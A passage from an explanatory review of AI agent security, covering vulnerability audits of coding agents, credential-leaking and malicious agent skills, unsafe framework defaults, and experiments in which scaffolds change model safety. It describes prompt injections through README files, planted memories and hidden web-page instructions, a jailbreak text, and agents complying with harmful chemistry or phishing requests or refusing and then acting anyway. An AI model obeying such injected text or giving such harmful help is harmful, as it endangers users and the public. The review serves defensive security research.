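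The alternative is to run the agent and try to trigger the flaw. Fengyu Liu and colleagues did this with AgentFuzz, described in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025). It traces the chains of function calls that lead to a sink, then has a language model write a prompt and keep revising it to steer the agent along one of those chains. AgentFuzz sends one prompt at a time, so it can miss flaws that appear only after the agent has done several steps of a task. In the comparison by Lv and colleagues, it confirmed three flaws in Langflow but none in the coding agent Aider, because none of its 30 starting prompts for Aider reached a sink.

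Lv and colleagues designed AgentLens for these longer attacks. It first maps the agent's parts and how data passes between them, marking suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards. It then looks for routes from something an outsider can influence, such as an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation. For each route, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in most of the tests) writes a hostile input and hides it in a realistic task of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the real agent on this task and checks whether the agent did something it should not have. Security experts review the results.

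The researchers tested AgentLens on five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. The maps contained 535 suspected weak points, from which AgentLens derived 70 routes. The attack worked on 44 of these routes, 12 of which have CVE numbers so far. Each agent had between six and twelve confirmed flaws, and an audit took about 40 minutes on average. In the comparison, AgentLens confirmed 11 flaws in Langflow and eight in Aider, where Agent Audit had confirmed three.

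The fall from 535 to 44 doesn't mean that the other weak points are safe, because a route can combine several of them and the researchers have no complete list of the flaws in these agents to compare with. As a test, they compiled a partial list of 20 publicly known flaws in an older version of OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so AgentLens's result probably didn't come just from the model's memory of the public reports.

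An attacker may need considerable help from the user to exploit a confirmed flaw. One of the flaws in Aider lets it fetch an internal web address on a cloud server that outsiders should not be able to reach. In the test, a project's README file (its introductory notes) presented the address as documentation. The user then asked Aider to fetch it, and Aider asked for confirmation. The code is at fault because it never checks where the address leads, but an attacker still needs a user to request the fetch and confirm it. In this test, AgentLens wrote the user's side of the conversation.

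Insecure software and unsafe behaviour are also hard to separate in the twelve CVEs. Some are ordinary bugs, such as a patch that can change files outside the project folder. In six of the twelve, judging by the published descriptions, the model follows or is misled by text in a README, a code comment, a coding standard or a tool's reply. The public record lists these six as software flaws, but a different model in the same scaffold might have ignored the text, so a count of such flaws depends partly on the model used.

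No audit can show how often attackers use a flaw. Auditors have the source code, their own test machine and as many attempts as they want, and they succeed if the attack works once. Real attackers may never find the flaw, or may have an easier way in, such as a gateway without a password. Measuring actual use requires records from running systems.

### Skills that leak credentials

Even a framework without flaws loads skills written by other people, and the code in those skills usually runs with the agent's permissions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied how skills handle credentials such as passwords and API keys. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of the marketplace SkillsMP.

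A search for suspicious code and wording left 3,156 candidate skills. The researchers tested each one in an isolated container, using Claude Code as the agent and giving it traceable fake credentials. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a planted instruction, such as a command in a web page to reveal the agent's key. In these runs, 1,427 skills did something suspicious, and three reviewers compared each one's behaviour with its description.

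The reviewers confirmed problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious. The careless skills had 1,371 separate issues, 73.5% of which exposed a credential in a log, debugging message or similar output. A programmer might print an access token to check that a login works, then forget to delete that line before publishing. This does little harm in an ordinary program on a private machine, but in an agent, printed output becomes part of the prompt. The token then goes to the model provider, and anyone who can influence the conversation may be able to get the model to repeat it. One skill for Google's office software printed its login tokens this way.

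The leak comes from combining two normal practices. Developers print values to find errors, and frameworks give agents the output of their tools because agents need it. The researchers suggest that frameworks remove anything that looks like a credential from the output before passing it to the model.

Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the 520 skills exploitable in normal use, but their test does not fully support that claim. They observed credentials appearing where they did not belong, mostly in output that the model reads, and an attacker would still need a way to extract them. Their classification also shows that 237 of the 437 careless skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and counted as vulnerable because planted instructions made them leak.

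They also report that 76.3% of the cases can be detected only by reading a skill's written instructions together with its code. This seems inconsistent with their own search, in which the code filter alone picked out 2,847 of the 3,156 candidates. Reading the instructions seems most useful for judging whether transferring credentials was part of the skill's stated purpose. The reviewers cleared 907 of the 1,427 suspicious skills on those grounds.

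Of the 437 careless skills, 107 had credentials written directly into their files, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. In about 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned help from an AI coding assistant. This doesn't show that assistants make the mistake more often than people do, because the corresponding figure for other skills is missing. After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. Deleting credentials from the original file doesn't help if a copy still contains them, so the owner also has to cancel them.

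### Malicious skills

Some skills are intentionally harmful. One in the sample offered weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. This can happen even if the agent's model behaves well, because the theft occurs in a script that the model may never have read. Of the 83 malicious skills, 55 contained code that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. More than a third of the 83 combined several techniques, typically disguising the harmful code so that a scanner would miss it.

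Other counts differ widely. In the ClawAudit paper, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by the security firm Koi Security, which reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace. Chen and colleagues cite a study that ran skills in a sandbox and confirmed 157 malicious ones among 98,380, or about 0.16%. Their own rate is 0.49%, about three times as high, although they looked only for skills that mishandle credentials. They also cite an analysis of 31,132 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

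The last figure counts any weakness that could lead to harm, so it does not mean that a quarter of skills are dangerous to install. The lower figures count only skills for which a reviewer or a test run established that the skill's author meant to do harm. The marketplaces also differ, and they were growing fast in early 2026, so a count could be out of date within weeks. Intent is also difficult to judge. One of the 83 skills, *badguy1*, combines remote control, a keylogger and a cryptocurrency miner, but its name suggests that it may be a demonstration.

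These are also counts of skills. They don't measure how many people installed one or lost anything as a result, and a single popular skill could do more damage than hundreds that nobody downloads.

SkillsMP removed all 83 skills after Chen and colleagues reported them, but removing a listing does not remove copies of the skill. One of the skills, advertised as an aid for trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, contained a disguised command that downloaded and ran a remote script. After someone reported it, the maintainers banned its publisher, but a search for its name still found four copies. Chen and colleagues traced one harmful payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

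## Unsafe defaults in security advisories and internet scans

The maintainers of an agent framework choose its default settings, including which computers may connect to it and whether callers must log in. Permissive defaults make the software easy to try on a laptop, but they can give strangers control of the machine when the program runs on a server they can reach. In 2026, researchers reported problems of this kind in the open-source projects PraisonAI, Ruflo, Paperclip and OpenClaw, and companies that scan the internet found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach.

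Who can reach a program depends partly on the network address where it listens for connections. At 127.0.0.1 (the loopback address, or "localhost"), it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. At 0.0.0.0, it accepts them through every network the machine is connected to. A firewall may still block outsiders, and a home router usually does, but a rented cloud server often has a public address that anyone can try to reach. A login adds separate protection, but some frameworks shipped with neither a localhost default nor a login.

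### Servers without a login

PraisonAI, a framework for running several agents together, includes an old web server that lets other programs start the owner's agents. OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the maintainers' advisory on this server (CVE-2026-44338) as *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026). The server's code turns authentication off and leaves the access token empty, so the function that should check callers approves all of them. Anyone who can reach the server can see which file defines the agents and run the workflow in that file. If the user starts the server directly, it listens on all networks.

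Leaving out a login does little harm when only the programmer can connect, which is roughly true on a laptop behind a router. Other people can often connect to a deployed server, but PraisonAI's maintainers recommended listening on all network interfaces with authentication off in their sample configuration for deploying an API server. The project also had a safer command that listens only on the local machine and can require a key, but the package still contained the old server up to version 4.6.33.

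The damage depends on the workflow. The old server ignores the text of the caller's message and runs the workflow the owner defined, so a stranger can't give the agents new instructions but can run it repeatedly at the owner's expense and read the results. This is a nuisance if the agents summarise news, and much worse if they write to customers.

Version 4.6.34 fixed the old server. But PraisonAI also has a command that writes a new server for the user, and until version 4.6.40 that command left authentication off without a warning. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) gives this second flaw a severity score of 9.8, against 7.3 for the first, apparently because the generated server passes the caller's input to agents that may have tools for running code. The higher score assumes that anyone who follows the documented quickstart gets a server that outsiders can reach. But the code quoted in the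 same entry makes the server listen only on the local machine. Outsiders can reach it if the user also copies the sample configuration from the documentation.

Ruflo, a framework for running groups of Claude Code and Codex agents, had a more dangerous default. Its MCP bridge passes the agents' tool calls to the programs that carry them out. The Hacker News reports that the bridge offered 233 tools, including ones that run commands, change databases, manage agents and store memories. Ruflo supplied a Docker Compose file, which lists the containers to start together and the ports on which they accept connections. If the file was used unchanged, the bridge listened on all networks and required no login. According to *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could run commands inside the bridge's container, read the owner's API keys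 and plant entries in the store of patterns from which the agents learn.

The arrangement makes sense if only Ruflo's own agents call the bridge. Noma Security, which found the flaw, told SecurityWeek that every agent action goes through the bridge. An outsider who reached it could use the agents' tools without having to get a model to call them.

Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and the maintainer, Reuven Cohen, published a fix within 24 hours. From version 3.16.3, the bridge listens only on the local machine, the command tool needs permission from the server, and the database requires a login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0, although a firewall could block the attack and the container limited what the attacker's commands could reach.

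Updating does not undo an earlier intrusion. A planted memory would keep influencing the agents after the owner had installed the fix, because the model would treat it as its own and nothing in the prompt would mark it as false. Noma therefore advised owners to replace their API keys, inspect the stored memories and rebuild the containers from a clean copy.

MCP Connect, which also links agents to outside programs, had much the same default. According to OSV's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026), its bridge accepts commands from anyone on the network until the installer sets access tokens.

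### Attacks through the owner's browser

Strangers can't connect directly to a program that listens only on the loopback address. But the owner's browser can, and it also runs code from strangers' websites. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* notes that people tend to overlook this when they rely on localhost to protect a program from outside access.

Browsers let a web page freely exchange data only with its own origin, meaning the same protocol, site name and port. DNS rebinding gets around this rule by making one site name resolve to two machines in turn. The browser first loads a page from the attacker's server. Later the name resolves to 127.0.0.1, the user's own machine, and because the name has not changed, the browser lets the page communicate with a program running there.

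Paperclip is a program for running what its developers call "zero-human companies", in which agents do the work. Its default desktop mode had no defence against DNS rebinding. According to *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), this mode treated every request that reached the loopback address as an administrator's, without requiring a password. This is safe as long as only the developer's own programs can send such requests, but DNS rebinding allowed a web page to send them too. Because a Paperclip administrator can set up an agent that runs a command on the machine, one visit to a hostile page could end with an attacker's command running under the developer's permissions. Layani works for Oasis Security, which found the flaw and sells software for controlling what agents can access.

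The fix makes Paperclip check the site name in each request and reject names it does not recognise. The maintainers also restricted which kinds of agent a user can import. NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* (2026) gives the first safe version as 0.3.1, while Layani advises owners in a blog post to install 2026.416.0 or later. The two version numbers follow different schemes, which makes it harder for owners to tell whether their copy is safe.

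Requiring a login did little to protect Paperclip's multi-user mode, because anyone could register without confirming an e-mail address and then approve their own request for a lasting API key. With that key, as Layani explains, they could import a ready-made company whose agent ran a command on the server. Creating the same company by hand required an administrator, but importing it did not, because the maintainers had treated an import as moving data, when it could also install a program. They now require an administrator for both. They kept open registration because Paperclip relies on it to bring in new users.

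The same mistake occurred elsewhere in Paperclip's code. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN400* (2026), from the security team of the French research network, reproduces several Paperclip advisories from April. According to one, a first patch closed the import route but not other routes that lacked the same check, so a newly registered user could obtain keys to other companies' agents. Another already listed malicious web pages and DNS rebinding as ways to reach the desktop mode.

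OpenClaw's one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253, also worked through the browser. The owner controls OpenClaw from a web page that stores a token, a secret string that authorizes the owner's commands. Before version 2026.1.29, this page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected immediately and sent the token. An attacker could therefore write a link containing the address of their own server, and an owner who clicked it would send the token there.

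According to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the attacker could then change the owner's sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the machine, even if the gateway listened only on the loopback address. Stricter settings would not have stopped this, because the attacker could use the stolen token to change them. The page now asks the owner to confirm any new gateway address, which helps only if the owner notices that the address is wrong. In March, the maintainers also changed the page to keep tokens in memory for the current browser tab instead of storing them, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26505* (2026).

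OpenClaw's trust in local connections caused another problem in February. OpenClaw limited the rate of password attempts but exempted connections from the same machine. TechIntelPro's *Oasis Security Exposes OpenClaw AI Agent Hijack Flaw* reports that a website could therefore use the owner's browser to guess the gateway's password at high speed, then register itself as a trusted device without the owner seeing a prompt. The maintainers released a fix in less than a day, according to Digital IT News' *Oasis Security Uncovers Critical OpenClaw Vulnerability*.

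In August, Oasis found a related flaw in NemoClaw, an agent product from the chip company NVIDIA that can run its model on the owner's machine. Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw Lets a Single Web Page Hijack* (2026) explains that NemoClaw started the model server listening on all networks, which switched off the server's check on site names. A web page could then use DNS rebinding to permanently change how the model behaved. A model that runs on a provider's servers is not exposed to this attack.

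Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a flaw (CVE-2026-53827) in which OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to an address on the same machine if the model had written that address into a tool call. The code is at fault for sending them, but whether it does so depends on what the model writes, which a prompt injection might influence.

### How a demonstration becomes a production server

PraisonAI's maintainers call their old server "legacy". Paperclip's open registration is the default in a Docker file named "quickstart", and the maintainer Shadow had warned beginners not to use OpenClaw. Such labels and warnings, like the word "experimental" on other projects, help people who read them and understand what they imply, but they don't change how the program runs. A user who follows an old tutorial and starts PraisonAI's legacy server still gets an open server.

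Example configurations may matter more than warnings. Someone setting up a server usually copies a working file and changes only the parts that cause trouble. A missing login causes no trouble at first, so nothing prompts the user to add one. An open port can seem useful, because it lets the user reach the agent from a phone or another computer. For PraisonAI's generated server, the sample file was less safe than the code because it replaced a local address with a public one.

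The maintainers wrote the configurations for PraisonAI's deployment and Ruflo's containers, and a user who followed them exactly got an unprotected service. That user is much less to blame than someone who deliberately opens a local program to the internet. Maintainers can reasonably reply that a person who puts a trial installation on the public internet shares the blame. OpenClaw's guidance, for example, is written for installations with one trusted operator, and some users ignore it. Maintainers also have a reason not to require a login, because beginners may give up at the extra step.

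Correcting an unsafe default that is already in use takes longer than publishing a new version. PraisonAI's deployment command writes the authentication setting into the server file it creates, so a file from an old version keeps the unsafe setting after the owner updates the package, until someone edits or recreates it. The same is true of a Docker file that a user has copied into their own project. The new package may also arrive late. According to the second PraisonAI advisory, 4.6.33 was still the newest version on PyPI, where most Python users get packages, on 16 May. If so, people who read about the flaw when GitHub published it on 11 May could not yet install a fixed version in the usual way.

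OpenClaw's maintainers released fixes so quickly in January that owners had to update repeatedly to stay protected. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) describes releases on 25, 29 and 30 January, the last of which closed a way out of the Docker sandbox that researchers found after the one-click fix. An owner who updated on the 29th and then waited a week would still have had a known serious flaw, and many owners had not updated at all.

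Alex Polyakov of the security firm Adversa AI told SecurityWeek that he had given up hope that repeated warnings would solve the problem. He released a free tool, SecureClaw, that runs 55 automatic checks on an OpenClaw installation. It can help owners who know they need it, but people who don't realize they are running an old version are the least likely to install it.

### What the scans counted

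Companies that scan the internet find installations by fingerprinting. They try to connect to large numbers of addresses and compare the responses with known features of the software, such as its web page title or favicon (the small icon in a browser tab). Censys, one of these companies, identified 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations as of 31 January 2026.

A larger count came from the firm SecurityScorecard. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, a search by page title found 24,034 installations, and a search by favicon had found 40,214 by the time the firm finished its report. Techzine presents the difference as growth during the investigation. Some of it may be, since OpenClaw was spreading fast, but a favicon search can also find installations that a title search misses. Measuring growth would require running the same search on different dates. The comparison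 with Censys's count has the same weakness.

| What SecurityScorecard counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Installations found by page title | 24,034 |
| Installations found by favicon | 40,214 |
| Distinct internet addresses | 28,663 |
| Installations with an active control panel | 23,505 |
| Installations judged open to remote code execution | 12,812 |

The 40,214 installations shared 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Some machines may run several copies of OpenClaw, and a single copy may answer on more than one port and be counted twice. The number of addresses may also differ from the number of machines, because cloud companies reassign addresses and one server can appear under two of them during a long scan.

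Some of the matches may be honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to imitate vulnerable software and record who attacks it. A good honeypot has the same title and icon as the real software. Neither Techzine nor SecurityWeek estimates how many of the installations were decoys, but researchers probably set up some because OpenClaw is a popular target.

Attackers also cannot necessarily take over every installation they can reach. Only 58% of the installations in the favicon count had an active control panel, and a panel may still require a token before accepting commands. SecurityScorecard judged just under a third of the 40,214 installations to be open to remote code execution. Techzine does not explain how SecurityScorecard determined this, but it reports that most installations ran versions released before the fixes for three serious flaws, so version numbers were probably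 an important part of the evidence.

None of the three flaws lets an attacker take over a server just by connecting to it. The one-click flaw works only if the owner opens a malicious link. The second is in OpenClaw's Mac app and requires a malicious project path, so it is unlikely to matter on most rented servers, and 45% of the installations ran on Alibaba's cloud. The third lets an attacker escape the Docker sandbox, but only after getting inside it. If the figure of 12,812 is based mainly on these flaws, it counts badly outdated installations, many of which a stranger could not have taken over without some action by the owner.

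A panel without a working login is more dangerous because an attacker does not need to exploit a flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its OpenClaw investigation (MITRE, 2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control panels on 25 January. The researcher read the credentials for connected services from OpenClaw's configuration file, then used the chat window to ask the agent to run its skills and gained full control of the container. Techzine does not report how many of the 23,505 active panels lacked a working login, which matters for estimating the danger.

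The scans also miss some vulnerable installations. A scanner cannot reach a gateway that listens only on the loopback address, but before version 2026.1.29 the owner of such a gateway could still lose control of it with one click. The number of people at risk from that flaw could have been far higher than any count of exposed servers.

Sources disagree about why so many installations were reachable. SecurityScorecard blames the default settings, claiming that OpenClaw automatically listened on all networks at port 18789. OpenClaw's later documentation describes a local-only gateway, with exceptions such as container images, but does not establish how the January versions behaved. Both accounts could be partly right if many of the exposed servers ran the container version, or if people who rented cloud servers opened the gateway themselves to reach it from home. The high share of installations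 on one cloud company's machines fits either of these explanations, and also an unsafe default.

### Attacks on exposed servers

Attackers look for new flaws quickly. GitHub published the PraisonAI advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026, and 3 hours and 44 minutes later the cloud security company Sysdig recorded a request aimed at that flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the request came from an automatic scanner that identified itself as CVE-Detector. The scanner made two passes eight minutes apart, each with about 70 requests in 50 seconds. The first looked for files and pages that many websites leave open by mistake, and the second looked for AI agents, including PraisonAI.

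The scanner requested the list of agents, which is enough to confirm that a server requires no login, but it did not start the workflow. Sysdig therefore has evidence that someone was compiling a list of vulnerable servers, but not of whether that person was a criminal or a researcher. The NVD had published its entry on 8 May, just over three days before the first recorded probe, which makes the interval less striking. Three days is still little time for an owner who updates software once a month.

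Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* mentions that attackers exploited a bug in the agent-building program Langflow within 20 hours, but it gives no number of victims.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), the official record of the Ruflo vulnerability, includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, from 9 July, the day the flaw became public. CISA knew of no exploitation at that time but judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. The assessment doesn't rule out later attacks.

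The evidence for attacks on OpenClaw is mixed. All four cases that MITRE describes, from 25 January to 3 February, were the work of security researchers. They involved the exposed panels, a harmful skill that researchers had planted in OpenClaw's marketplace, the one-click flaw, and a web page with hidden instructions. The firm HiddenLayer showed that the web page could get the model to run a script that added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then keep sending the agent orders remotely. Closing the gateway to outsiders would not have prevented this, because the agent fetched the page itself.

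MITRE classifies most of the techniques on its OpenClaw list as demonstrated only, not used in real attacks. The exceptions include tampered skills and the theft of data through an agent's own tools. SecurityWeek reported in February that attackers were still exploiting old versions of OpenClaw, but gave no details of the victims or their losses. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier data breaches, but this does not establish that anyone broke in through the agent. The link may mean only that a company with a history of breaches also runs OpenClaw.

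### The defaults of OpenClaw 2.0

By the time OpenClaw 2.0 was released on 30 August 2026, the maintainers had fixed the one-click and password-guessing flaws, so an outsider had fewer ways to get in than in January. The defaults for what the agent may do once it receives an order had changed much less, and the sandbox and approval prompts were still off.

A review in The Register on 31 August criticised the release for making OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default. It also criticised OpenClaw's secret store for saving passwords and API keys to disk unencrypted. A program with permission to read the owner's files, such as an agent outside a sandbox, may therefore be able to read those passwords and keys.

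Version 2.0 also lets several people share a session. According to The Register, the controls for this feature do not include network or file-system boundaries. The feature relies on settings meant for one trusted operator, so an owner who invites a colleague into a session has to trust that colleague with everything the agent can reach.

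## Experiments that compare the same model with and without a scaffold

The model inside an agent may still comply with harmful requests after the gateway is closed and the code is fixed. The most direct test of the scaffold's effect is to give the same model the same harmful requests on its own and inside the scaffold, then compare how often it complies. In such experiments, results have ranged from a modest improvement in safety to an increase in harmful answers of 70 percentage points.

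Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, define the measure as a subtraction:

change in ASR = ASR with the scaffold − ASR of the base model

If a model gives harmful help on 1 of 50 requests without a scaffold and on 12 of 50 inside one, its attack success rate (ASR) rises from 2% to 24%, a change of +22 percentage points. A negative change means the agent is safer than the model alone. The model is identical in both conditions, so a difference too large for chance must come from the scaffold, although the difference doesn't show which part of the scaffold caused it.

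An agent's high attack success rate may have little to do with its scaffold, so measuring the scaffold's effect requires testing the model alone as well. Under one attack, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 56% of requests on its own and to 58% inside DrugAgent, a scaffold for drug discovery. That agent is unsafe, but the scaffold added only two percentage points.

### A browser agent, one part at a time

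In 2024, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues published BrowserART, a set of harmful browsing tasks that gave an early sign of a large difference between a model in chat and the same model as an agent. Shahriar and colleagues report that GPT-4o complied with 12% of BrowserART's direct requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), Chiang, Lee and colleagues used requests and imitation websites from Kumar's group to look for the cause.

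The researchers tested one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in the open-source framework OpenHands. They ran ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing e-mail, three times each. People did most of the grading, on a five-level scale: a clear refusal, a refusal followed by action, action without objection, a workable harmful plan, and a completed harmful task. The researchers then added parts of the scaffold to the bare model one by one. The results below are converted from percentages into numbers of runs.

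| Set-up (30 runs each) | Clear refusals | Harmful plans | Completed harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 | 0 | not possible |
| Request also in the system prompt | 28 | 2 | not possible |
| Plus one action at a time | 22 | 8 | not possible |
| Plus event history and web pages (full agent) | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Full agent on real websites | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The paper's headline figures are 0% for the model alone, which refused in all 30 runs, and 46.6% for the web agent. The 46.6% (14 of 30 runs) counts every run in which the agent never objected, including some in which it made no workable harmful plan. The agent completed the harmful task in ten runs (33.3%), which is still a large change from the model alone.

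OpenHands puts the user's request in the system prompt so that the agent keeps track of its goal over many steps. This change alone reduced refusals by two, and both could have come from the same request. Having the model choose one action at a time reduced refusals by six more, but it made no difference when the request was not in the system prompt. When the model planned all its actions in advance, refusals fell by three instead of six. Adding the event history last reduced refusals by another six but produced only two more harmful plans.

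Chiang and colleagues suggest explanations for each drop. Safety training may rarely include a user's request in the system prompt, a harmful purpose may be harder to recognise in a single click, and long web pages may distract the model. Refusals fell when the researchers added these parts, but the experiment doesn't test the explanations. The researchers also added the event history at the same time as live web pages and the ability to act on them, so any of the three could have caused that drop.

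OpenHands also has a model rewrite the user's goal before the agent starts. Removing this step produced four more clear refusals but didn't reduce the number of completed harmful tasks, which stayed at ten. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The model rewrote a request to talk someone into revealing their social security number by e-mail as an instruction to visit the mail site and summarise what it does. The new goal was harmless, so the agent had no reason to refuse it, and carrying it out would not have completed the harmful task.

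The researchers had expected the model to refuse less often on imitation websites because it could tell that they were fake. But it clearly refused even less often on real sites, in only three runs. It completed just one harmful task there, apparently because the real pages were too complicated for it. An agent better at using websites might have completed more. In seven runs the model refused and then acted anyway, usually after a failed login or a similar error.

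The exact percentages mean little because they come from one model, one framework and ten requests, and repeating a request three times adds less information than testing three different requests. In the paper's examples, the request also follows a jailbreak text that tells the model to ignore its moral obligations and claims that nothing it does can affect anyone. The results may therefore show how well the model resists a hostile prompt better than they show how it responds to a plain request.

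### Bias and truthfulness in three simple scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a much larger experiment, found much smaller effects on average. It tested the February 2026 versions of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The models answered up to 2,617 questions directly and in three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers after exclusions. Gringras publicly registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data, which made it hard to choose them to fit the results.

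The questions come from four established benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The fourth mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, to test whether a model can tell them apart. The first three are multiple choice. Gringras reports the share of safe answers, so a lower figure means more failures.

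One scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first could revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate model calls known as workers, and combined their answers.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within two percentage points as negligible. For ReAct and multi-agent, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference from direct answers lay inside that margin. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference, which could happen because the experiment was too small.

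Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, causing about one extra failure for every 14 questions (1 ÷ 0.073 = 13.7). In medicine, the equivalent figure is called the number needed to harm. The figure here depends heavily on the mix of questions. It is about five for TruthfulQA and 12 for BBQ, but map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points on the benchmark of dangerous and harmless requests.

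Much of the loss happened because the scaffold dropped the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found options in 75 of the questions that entered the splitting step. In the prompts sent to the workers, options appeared in none of the 150 first sub-questions, 3 of the 148 second sub-questions and 5 of the 125 third sub-questions. The final call included the full question, but also the workers' answers, most of which were written without the options.

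To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into the workers' prompts and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, recovering 29 of the 32 it had lost. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered a little under two thirds of their losses, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Losing the options therefore explains almost all of the drop in Opus 4.6 but none of it in Llama 4. However, the test changed two things at once, because the new prompt also told the workers to consider the options.

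A model that gets a factual question wrong after the scaffold removes the answer choices has not obviously become less aligned. Gringras likewise says that anyone who uses this scaffold will get the worse answers, but that the scores do not straightforwardly measure a loss of alignment.

### Opposite changes in one average

The effect of map-reduce on sycophancy varied widely by model. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6, or about 84 more sycophantic answers in 500, and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. It changed by +3.3 points for GPT-5.2, −4.2 for DeepSeek and +1.2 for Mistral. Because these changes largely cancel out, the pooled share rose by only 0.4 points, from 33.8% to 34.2%.

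Gringras suggests that the models split the questions differently. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, compared with about a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 46.0% of cases when its sub-questions left these details out and in 18.7% when they included them. This mechanism is plausible, but Opus may be more sycophantic anyway on questions that invite such details. Llama 4's starting score was also so low that it had far more room to improve than to get worse.

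The average for the multi-agent scaffold also combines changes in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the others. To find the cause, Gringras tested chains of four model calls that differed only in their review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often answered that the question couldn't be settled, even when the passage settled it. Since the number of calls was the same, the wording must have caused the difference. Similar instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama 4.

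The reassuring ReAct result also has a weakness. The scaffold called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, and just 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with data on tool use included a tool call. In the other three quarters, the model gave a single reply, much as in the direct condition. None of the scaffolds could read mail, search the web or run commands on a computer.

Gringras also tested some existing frameworks on 50 BBQ questions each. In LangChain, a sequence of bias reviews lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 24 points. LangChain's own map-reduce chain, whose workers see the original question, lowered it by four points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28 on the same questions. Four points is only two questions, but the gap between the two versions fits the explanation that missing text causes much of the drop in accuracy. It also means that a result for one "map-reduce"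 program may not apply to another.

Gringras tested Claude Opus 4.6 and also used it as the main tool for building the testing software. Leaving it out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main result does not depend on Opus.

### Harmful chemistry requests in science agents

Lee and colleagues tested plainly harmful requests on scaffolds that other researchers had built for scientific work. They ran four GPT models in each of five scaffolds and gave every combination the same 50 requests for help making chemical compounds more dangerous, submitting each request three times. Their main score, pass@3, counts a request as successful if at least one of the three answers is harmful.

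| Harmful answers to direct requests (pass@3, %) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's figure from 2% to 72% without any jailbreak or disguise in the request. ChemToolAgent and Biomni also had substantial effects on this model, while STELLA had none. No scaffold raised the figure for GPT-6-Luna. Each request counts for two percentage points, so many of the smaller differences in the table, including the decreases, come from one or two requests.

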